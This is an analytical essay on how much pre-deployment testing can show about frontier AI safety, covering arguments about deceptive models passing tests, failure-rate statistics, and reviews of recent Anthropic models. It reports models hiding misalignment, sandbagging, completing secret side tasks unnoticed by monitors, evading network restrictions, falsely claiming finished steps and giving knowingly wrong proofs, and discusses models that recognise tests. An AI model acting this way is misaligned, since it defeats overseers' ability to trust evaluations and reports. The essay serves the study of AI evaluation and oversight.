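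People who believe in gradual carry-over should lose confidence if a repaired fault returns in a stronger model, or if a method works for several generations and then fails badly without smaller failures first. Either could happen without a catastrophe, so their position is testable, at least while people can still understand what the models are doing.

### The argument from the first irreversible test

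Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The disagreement is over how useful this information is once a system could kill the people studying it.

He argues that developers cannot train a model by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so training has to happen at a level of ability where a misaligned model is not yet a threat. The good behaviour the model learns there must then survive a drastic change in conditions, because greater intelligence gives it new options, both in the world and in its own thinking. Some problems will appear for the first time, and others that an early patch had suppressed may return.

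One of those problems is a model's tendency to make itself look more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky supposes that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems naturally appear. About half of the problems would then appear only after models had begun to disguise their behaviour. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in the lab, but they would have to guess correctly what those problems were. Christiano replies that researchers can study the tendency to disguise behaviour in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the rest.

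Yudkowsky also expects abilities to generalise further than good aims do. If a model has a false belief, its predictions come out wrong and training corrects it. If its goal matches the intended one in every training case but differs elsewhere, training has no error to correct. His example is evolution, which selected humans strictly for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. Christiano considers this a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training, and he suggests animal breeding instead. If careful breeders selected humans for friendliness, he thinks, the result would probably be humans who were friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though that friendliness might break down far beyond it.

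In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "After", when it could do so if it preferred to. Every safe test happens Before. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they compare such testing to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so they can learn little from his restraint about what he would do with an army.

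A developer could try to test a model by falsely persuading it that it is in a position to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this only tests a model that is weak enough to be fooled and has imaginary weapons, whereas the dangerous model would have found or built a real way out and would understand it in detail. To predict the dangerous model's behavior from the weaker one's, researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and that theory would itself be untested. They point out that Newtonian mechanics had an enormous record of successful predictions and only small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but would still have given wrong answers for a spacecraft traveling at close to the speed of light.

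If they are right, waiting longer does not by itself produce the missing evidence. A developer that delays use for 90 days gets 90 more days of results from the wrong conditions. It still lacks a theory good enough to connect those results to the conditions that matter, and nobody knows how long developing one would take.

The alignment researcher in the *non-review* discussion replied by extending the story of Bob. There would be many Bobs, each with a real job that carried more responsibility than the last, from intern to manager to mayor to governor of a province. People would see plenty of failures before any Bob ruled the world. But this does not answer a sceptic's objection, raised earlier in the thread, that moving continuously between two points does not remove the need to generalise from one to the other. Some Bob will still be the first who could seize power and keep it, and no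 earlier Bob will have faced the same choice.

The sceptic is right about that, but a difference in conditions does not show that failure is likely. As another participant remarked, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. There has to be a reason why this particular change matters, and the proposed reason is incentive. A system that cannot win has reason to behave well whatever it wants, and it loses that reason once it can win. This is a strong argument if the system already wants something its developers would oppose. If it doesn't, the opportunity to win gives it no reason to change. The argument from irreversibility therefore shows how serious a mistake would be, but the probability of a mistake still depends on what kind of systems ordinary training produces. A Lawfare review of the book similarly calls its central thesis unproven, because the thesis depends on open questions,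 including how hard alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman system.

It is hard to say what should count against Yudkowsky's view, because people might not survive the direct test. But some of his claims apply to earlier models. He expects sharp gains in ability that cause existing patches to fail, so a long run of gradual progress in which patches keep working should somewhat lower confidence in his view. Christiano goes further and says that if Yudkowsky's intuitions really rest on evidence, they should lead to better predictions than other people's.

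Sceptics in the *non-review* discussion disagreed about what evidence would persuade them. One asked for either near-zero failure on safety-relevant tasks within the models' abilities or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, but said even this probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because researchers would then mistake falling rates for progress. Anyone who holds that position consistently will not accept any behavioural test as decisive, however early it arrives.

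### When a deceptive model passes the same tests

Testing can fail even when no system could defeat humanity. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes the difficulty of testing whether capable systems are safe when they might be able to deceive their testers. A model will behave as an aligned model would if it has a goal its developers would object to, can predict that they would retrain or withdraw it if they knew, and has a good idea of what they hope to see.

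Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, shows how little a passed test is worth in that case. Take some invented numbers. Before the test, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is aligned and a 20% chance that it is misaligned. An aligned model passes 95% of the time, since it sometimes makes mistakes. Call the chance that a misaligned model passes *q*. Then

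P(aligned, given a pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × *q*)

| If misaligned, the model would | *q* | Chance it is aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Make no attempt to hide it | 5% | 98.7% |
| Hide it well | 90% | 80.9% |
| Pass exactly as often as an aligned model | 95% | 80.0% |

A single pass is strong evidence that a model is not openly misaligned, but if a misaligned model would hide well, the pass raises the probability that the model is aligned by less than one percentage point. Ten independent passes would raise the figure in the middle row to about 87%, but similar tests are not independent, because a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the others. To reach 99% with one pass, the developer would need *q* to be below 4%, which means the test would have to catch more than 96% of misaligned models, including those trying to avoid detection.

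In practice, a developer won't know which sort of misaligned model it might have. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance of an open troublemaker and a 5% chance of a good hider. A pass then raises the probability of alignment to about 94%, but hiders now account for about six-sevenths of the remaining risk, up from a quarter. Running the test again will help much less, because the first pass has mostly ruled out open troublemakers, which are easier to detect.

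In the middle row, the test raises the probability only from 80% to 80.9%. The obvious source for the initial 80% is evidence from earlier models. Tests on models too weak to deceive anyone are fairly informative, so 80% may be too low if the methods that aligned those models still work, but it may be far too high if the new model differs from them in the way Yudkowsky fears. The developer cannot tell which is true from the new model's good behaviour, because it would be expected in both cases. To distinguish them, the developer would need evidence that aligned and deceptive models produce at clearly different rates, perhaps from their internal workings.

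### Easy, intermediate and hard scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* treats the difficulty of alignment as unknown. In its optimistic, or easy, scenario, the methods that would largely suffice include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, and Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides much of the training. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large enough scientific effort can prevent it. In "medium-easy" ones, improving methods like Constitutional AI would achieve a lot, while in "medium-hard" ones, interpretability may be the best hope. In the pessimistic, or hard, scenario, nobody should build very advanced AI.

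Anthropic planned research for all three scenarios, seeking better ways to make systems safe and to measure how safe they are. If alignment is easy, the measurements would show that. If it is close to impossible, the safety methods would keep failing, and good measurements would help convince everybody else of that. But the signs of a hard scenario might appear suddenly and be difficult to spot, so Anthropic said it should act as if it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

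That puts the burden of proof on the optimist. A 24-hour review before widespread internal use is hard to reconcile with that burden unless Anthropic already had strong evidence from earlier models, so this decision also depends on that evidence carrying over to the new model.

Failures and successes should shift the odds by different amounts. If researchers work hard on a problem and their methods keep failing, the hard scenario becomes more probable. If the methods succeed, the easy scenario becomes more probable relative to the hard one only to the extent that the hard one would have led us to expect failure by now. For example, Leike's results from 2025 are evidence against a world in which reinforcement learning quickly produces deception that nobody can train away. They are much weaker evidence against a world in which the trouble starts once people no longer understand what models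 are doing, because we would expect good results in 2025 in that world too. Evidence against early trouble can therefore make both the easy world and the world of late trouble more probable.

Two people can reason correctly in this way and still disagree. Someone who starts out thinking late trouble is likely will still think so, because nothing observed so far distinguishes it from the easy scenario. Anthropic's approach is sensible under uncertainty, but the uncertainty may not shrink before the company has to act.

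### If evidence carries over only in part

By December 2026 OpenAI was warning that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models "may no longer be sufficient for the next". This is partly because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistencies in a simulated task, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to its successor. But old tests still have some value. In a recent OpenAI study, models that scored better on one evaluation also tended to behave better in real use, although the evaluation did not accurately predict how often some of them would respect warnings there.

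A test that compares a new model with the old one could show a developer that the new model behaves better without showing whether it behaves well enough. The new model will usually get harder and more sensitive work, so behaving better than the old one may not be sufficient.

How much carries over also depends on what the developer changed. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* raises the possibility that a future developer will train a system from scratch with a better learning algorithm, and that the result will be very different from today's language models. Little of the evidence about today's models might then carry over. The alignment researcher who described the series M₁, M₂ and so on acknowledged that superintelligence might require a completely different approach, but thought this possibility should make people expect superintelligence later. Smaller changes are harder to judge. As Kaplan's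 figures showed, a successor can have almost the same pretraining loss as its predecessor and still be more capable.

Partial carry-over would still save time. With the hypothetical 40-day programme, a developer that waits 14 days could repeat about a third of the tests before use and rely on older results for the rest. With a one-day wait, it could repeat only a fortieth. The developer would also have to choose the right tests to repeat. If the new model can distinguish the old tests from real use, rerunning them won't be enough, and someone will first have to build more realistic versions.

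Smaller changes between models reduce the risk at each step but mean more steps. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a verdict has a 95% chance of remaining true from each model to the next. If nobody refreshes the evidence, the chance that it is still true after ten models is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a new model every 30 days, ten models take 300 days. Christiano's argument for gradual learning depends on people studying each generation, so it does not support carrying an old verdict forward indefinitely.

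In AI research inside a laboratory in 2026, people can probably still find and correct most failures, which favours Christiano's view. The exception is a failure that affects the next round of evidence. If a model corrupts its successor's training data, or helps to write a test that misses the successor's faults, the developer may carry forward a conclusion that was already wrong.

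## How much failure-free operation would show that serious failures are rare

If earlier results apply only partly to a new model, its developer needs new ones. The simplest kind is a record of the new model working without a serious failure. How long the record must be depends on how rare serious failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every task, and that the tasks are independent. It gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

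(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n after n tasks without a failure. The bound is about 1% after 300 tasks and about 0.1% after 3,000, and no number of tasks brings it to zero.

Many safety tests are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. Such a model has a 59.4% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts, but the largest test suite in the paper's review has 2,100.

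Developers also report results in ways that make the rule hard to apply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of a single task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as *n*. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, the reader can't tell whether it ran ten or ten thousand.

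### From completions to days

By the same equation, about 3/*p* trials are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Anthropic reported that some unwanted behaviours of Mythos Preview versions, such as attempts to get around restrictions, occurred in under 0.01% of completions, and others, such as clear dishonesty, in under 0.0002%. (A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task involves many of them.) At those rates, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would take about 30,000 completions for the first group and 1.5 million for the second. The actual rates were below these limits, so more completions would be needed.

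To convert this into time with made-up numbers, suppose each user gets 200 completions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. A test group of 20 people would then get 4,000 a day, and a company of 2,000 people would get 400,000.

| Failure rate | Completions needed | Test group | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 7.5 days | Under 2 hours |
| 1 in 500,000 (0.0002%) | 1.5 million | 375 days | 3.75 days |
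| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 2,050 years | About 20 years |

The strict standard in the last row is defensible. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times.

A 24-hour review is much shorter than most of these times. In one day, the test group would have a 33% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 behaviour and less than a 1% chance of seeing the 1-in-500,000 behaviour. On the first day of company-wide use, the chance of seeing the rarer one rises to 55%, although the model is the same. Rare failures tend to appear only once use is broad because the expected number of failures is proportional to the number of trials, which increases 100-fold in this example when access opens.

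Broad use also brings more varied work. In its retrospective on the 24-hour review, Anthropic wrote that many of the worst behaviours are rare enough that finding them takes a large number of transcripts, and that restricting access to a few people limits the range of settings in which they see the model.

One failure in 500,000 may be acceptable if the failure is a misplaced file. For serious or irreversible harm, the acceptable rate depends on how much the developer plans to use the model. Suppose the developer plans *N* completions and will tolerate a 10% chance of one such failure. Then the failure rate *p* can be at most about 0.1/*N*, and the rule of three requires 3 ÷ (0.1/*N*) = 30*N* failure-free trials, or thirty times the planned use. A month of company-wide use would require two and a half years of failure-free testing at the same volume, or 25 years if the developer will tolerate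 only a 1% chance.

### The precedent in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls this requirement reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

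It is hard to prove that a system meets the requirement. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for one failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel reduces the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

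One possible shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program they discuss, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

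The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, a simultaneous failure is extremely unlikely. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong.

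Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours of failure-free operation, the probability of at least *t* more is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without failure justify only even odds of another 1,000. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence can test for less time, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure essentially has to have that confidence before testing starts.

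A development method's good record gives only limited assurance about the next model. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who treats every success rate as equally likely at the start should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten aligned models in a row, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, and this assumes that the eleventh is no harder to align than the others.

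Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier work after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the checking program could recognise a wrong answer. They also explained that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence, and that, contrary to common belief, they had not set a fixed numerical limit.

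### What safety-critical industries rely on instead

One way these industries kept using software was to require less reliability from it. Under the British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate, redundant mechanisms. Engineers also put critical functions into small, simple subsystems and changed trusted designs a little at a time. Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them.

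Civil aviation relied on prescribed good practice and documentation because its standards body did not trust the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting a method that could not demonstrate it. In 2011 they complained that the industry still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked.

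For AI laboratories, separate safeguards are more promising than formal proof. A large language model is complex and its behaviour comes from training, so there is no complete specification for a proof to check it against. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 10,000, and an automated monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the misses are independent of the circumstances that lead to an attempt, harm gets through once in a million tasks. Supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 tasks without an attempt, and supporting the second takes about 300 staged attempts, all caught. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the combined system directly would take about three million tasks without harm getting through.

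The reduction in required testing depends on the same independence assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If the model makes its attempts mainly where the monitor is weak, the true failure rate could be close to one in 10,000.

### Why a clean record may be worth less than its length

Dependence between trials can also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 30,000 clean completions came from 300 sessions of 100 each. If failure depends mostly on how a session begins, the developer has effectively run 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%.

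The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the record. If a model deletes important data whenever it has both a tight deadline and administrator access, and this combination occurs in one task in 10,000, the measured failure rate is 0.01%. In a new job that always involves both, the rate is 100%. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, but the company warned that the rate might be higher in other kinds of use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) ties each estimate to an explicit set of reference prompts. This makes the estimate reproducible, but a developer still has to judge whether real work resembles those prompts.

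A model may act differently when the stakes are real, and one that behaves well strategically during trials can produce a failure-free record of any length. Even if the model has no such strategy, failure-free trials are evidence only if reviewers would have noticed a failure. If reviewers recognise half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many trials to support the same conclusion, and no number of trials can show that a kind of failure is rare if reviewers cannot recognise it.

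Finally, the count of failure-free completions restarts with each new model. At the hypothetical company-wide volume, a model used for 30 days produces 12 million completions, so even a perfect record would give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in four million by the time its successor arrived. Strictly, a repair also restarts the count, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one.

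### Faster ways to find rare failures

Near-misses also provide evidence, although these calculations count each trial only as a pass or a fail. When Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour during training, it found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01%. At those rates, it takes about 6,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and about 30,000 to have the same chance of seeing a successful one. Developers can therefore learn about some dangerous tendencies before they cause damage.

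*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing a bad answer, which may be above zero even if the model answered safely when tested. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, across their tests of the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. It also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

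Another technique, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the sample. Researchers create an unsafe version of the model, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to give it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would usually contain no failures. But the unsafe version may rarely produce some kinds of failure that the original is prone to. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate unstable or cause it to collapse.

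Adversarial search, by people or AI agents, is often the quickest way to find a rare failure because the searchers try the situations where they expect one. But if they find nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because they did not choose their cases at random from the model's real work. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the searchers are good at finding failures.

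Running copies in parallel saves the most calendar time, and copies of a model are much easier to obtain than spare aircraft. If 1,000 copies each produce one completion a minute, they reach 1.5 million in just over a day. This makes it feasible in principle to test for a 1-in-500,000 failure before internal use, if the developer has enough realistic tasks and can reliably check the results. Three billion completions would still take nearly six years at that rate. Extra copies also don't shorten a single long task, so testing for a failure that appears only in the third week of a project takes three weeks.

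## Tests run before internal use and before release

Until February 2026, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot of a model in training as soon as its results suggested it was ready. They could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands on a real computer. Anthropic changed this practice because Claude Mythos Preview was improving so much in training. For 24 hours, the company kept the first usable version out of these tools and gave it only to a small testing group, while people from its alignment, interpretability and security teams looked for reasons not to allow wider use.

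### What the 24-hour review checked and missed

Anthropic ran about a dozen sets of quick checks in parallel. One was a large automated audit of the kind Leike relies on. The team also ran this audit after suppressing the model's internal signals associated with noticing a test. Other checks looked at whether the model could get around safeguards, whether it did badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), and how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning. The team replayed a week of real requests that employees had made to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders considered a single recommendation based on all these checks before they lifted the block.

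The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with theft even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes a hidden plan more plausible. It claimed to have completed steps it had not, and it knowingly gave incorrect proofs for difficult math problems.

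The review finished before staff began using Mythos Preview in these tools, but Anthropic later wrote that the model's most concerning behaviour came to light only when staff used it under monitoring. The review missed this behaviour partly because it was rare and there were few testers. The automated auditor also has trouble simulating very long work sessions, which worried Anthropic most, and the one-day deadline encouraged people to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that next time it should first try the tests on an earlier snapshot to find their flaws.

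A longer review would have fixed only some of these problems. In a week, the team could have produced more transcripts and repaired faulty tests, but it still would not have had a realistic simulation of a long session on a networked computer. Anthropic says that fully testing behaviour in such settings outside real use remains difficult.

Some of the tests would also have missed the extra risk from Mythos Preview however long they ran, because they checked only whether it behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 in the same situation. All the versions that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations and decisions. Anthropic attributes the extra risk to the model's greater abilities and to the new kinds of work that people could give it.

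Anthropic called the exercise a coarse check, thought it worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It is hard to tell whether the company did, because neither its June system card for Mythos 5 nor its July card for Claude Opus 5 has a separate section on a review before internal use. Anthropic may have repeated the review without giving it a separate section.

The amount of work behind the full alignment assessments seems to have varied too. Anthropic mentions "many hundreds of hours of expert time" for Mythos Preview and "over a hundred hours" for Mythos 5, although it gives the same rough numbers of transcripts for both. These phrases are vague, and a team that already has its tools needs less time. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip laborious studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because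 the results would probably not change its assessment of the risk. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it could rely partly on what it knew about Fable 5. This is reasonable if Anthropic has ranked the two models correctly.

Claude Opus 4.7, released between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, is an example of a model assessed on a tight schedule. According to AllThings.How, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of its alignment findings on Opus 4.7 for review. Mythos Preview commented that staff had assembled the assessment under time pressure, that some questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed and released Opus 4.7.

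### How long outside evaluators have had

Outside evaluators often get a model only shortly before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access times that developers and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did the initial research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries could still be wrong. The last row below comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the others come from miclchen.

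| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
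| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. No evaluator in the table spent that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving a first version four weeks before release and testing for three weeks. For Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute had 15% of the recommended time.

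These figures cover only disclosed durations, so they may not be typical. They also don't show a steady decline, since METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 to 12 days for the o1 models to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But NPR's reporting suggests short notice was still common in late 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

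Evaluators with little time attempt less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with Astra, cut the scope of its work, and then got only four days. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, although it has indicated that its real testing window was shorter. It declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo reached no formal conclusion, so the lack of a warning from it about Opus 4.6 isn't good news.

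The evaluators may also be testing a version that customers never get. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. Four business days leave little room for a second round, and without one, outsiders can't confirm that any faults they find have been fixed.

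Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the lack of time on the companies' bargaining power, which lets them nearly dictate the terms of access. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No such law existed when NPR spoke to him, and the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

Even if every evaluator had the recommended 20 business days, the results could come too late for internal use. Suppose an outside evaluator had received Mythos Preview on the first day of the 24-hour review and taken four weeks, or 28 days. The lead time would have been 43 − 28 = +15 days for the limited release and 1 − 28 = −27 days for internal use. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before capability research would raise the second figure only to −14 days.

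A single team that spent four weeks evaluating each model could have kept up with Anthropic's recent frontier releases, but not with all its releases. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview on 7 April, for Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, for Mythos 5 on 9 June, for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and for Opus 5 on 24 July. The average gap was just under 22 days, so a team evaluating every model in turn would have fallen behind. However, Mythos 5 was the only one of the last five that Anthropic said advanced its frontier, and it came 63 days after Mythos Preview, which left ample time for a four-week evaluation. The same evaluation would barely have fitted between Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training about 30 days apart.

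### When new models outgrow the tests

Evaluators also need time to write tests that are hard enough. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. These tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR told Anthropic that finding one by testing alone would require METR to develop more hard tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

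Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests of research ability. It had designed them so that a model that failed would clearly be too weak to speed up AI research much. Mythos 5 passed the threshold for top human performance on every test but one. The exception was building a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests and the threshold was 90%. Anthropic stopped relying on these tests to show that a model was below its risk threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier risk reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

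Staff experience with the model mostly replaced the tests. Anthropic says its main reason for concluding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold was that staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. This is probably better evidence than a saturated test, and Anthropic had it before the June release. But a company can't collect this evidence before internal use, because it comes from that use. If Mythos 5 had been able to replace senior researchers, staff would have found out by giving it their work.

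Old tests can also contain errors that take a long time to find. While evaluating Mythos 5, Anthropic found a fault in a test that asks a model to make a small language model train faster. The results depended partly on which processor the test ran on, and this had affected all past runs, including those for Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from about 42 times to about 61 times. The error did little harm, because the general picture of rapid improvement didn't change. But the corrected number for Mythos Preview came about two months after its system card and more than three months after its first internal use.

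Comparing models is even harder if the developer changes the threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic raised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by rewording it, though the company calls the change a clarification. If so, the finding that Opus 4.8 was below the new threshold doesn't show that it was below the old one.

### Models that recognise a test

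More time and harder tasks would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness. To measure it, developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask the model whether it is in a test. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs that it is considering the possibility without writing it down.

These methods can give very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of written remarks about being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi predicted that later models would get better at telling the two apart and mention it less. If so, fewer remarks could mean that models were noticing tests more easily.

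Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found evidence that the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so nobody could say whether 29% was an increase. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

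The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the more evaluators may underestimate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 29% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.71%, which is close enough to the truth for most purposes. If it suspects 99% of them, they will measure 0.01% and underestimate the problem a hundredfold. Anthropic's view of the 29% figure is therefore defensible, provided that the model's suspicions are spread fairly evenly across the tests. They may not be, because scenarios that give a model the chance to do something terrible are often contrived. If the 29% consists largely of such scenarios, evaluators may learn very little about the behaviour that matters most.

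Researchers can check this by suppressing the internal signals of awareness and running the tests again. If the model then behaves much worse, the original results overstated how well it behaves. AllThings.How reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before release. Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, but suppressing this awareness did not change its behaviour dramatically. Anthropic concluded that the awareness was unlikely to be hiding egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of settings it tested. It also used real isolated computers and its own code in some audits, which the model seemed to find difficult to tell apart from real work. However, Mythos 5 could often identify tests when asked to, both in Anthropic's tests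 and in those of the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also found that its measures of awareness disagreed, partly because the term covers several different things.

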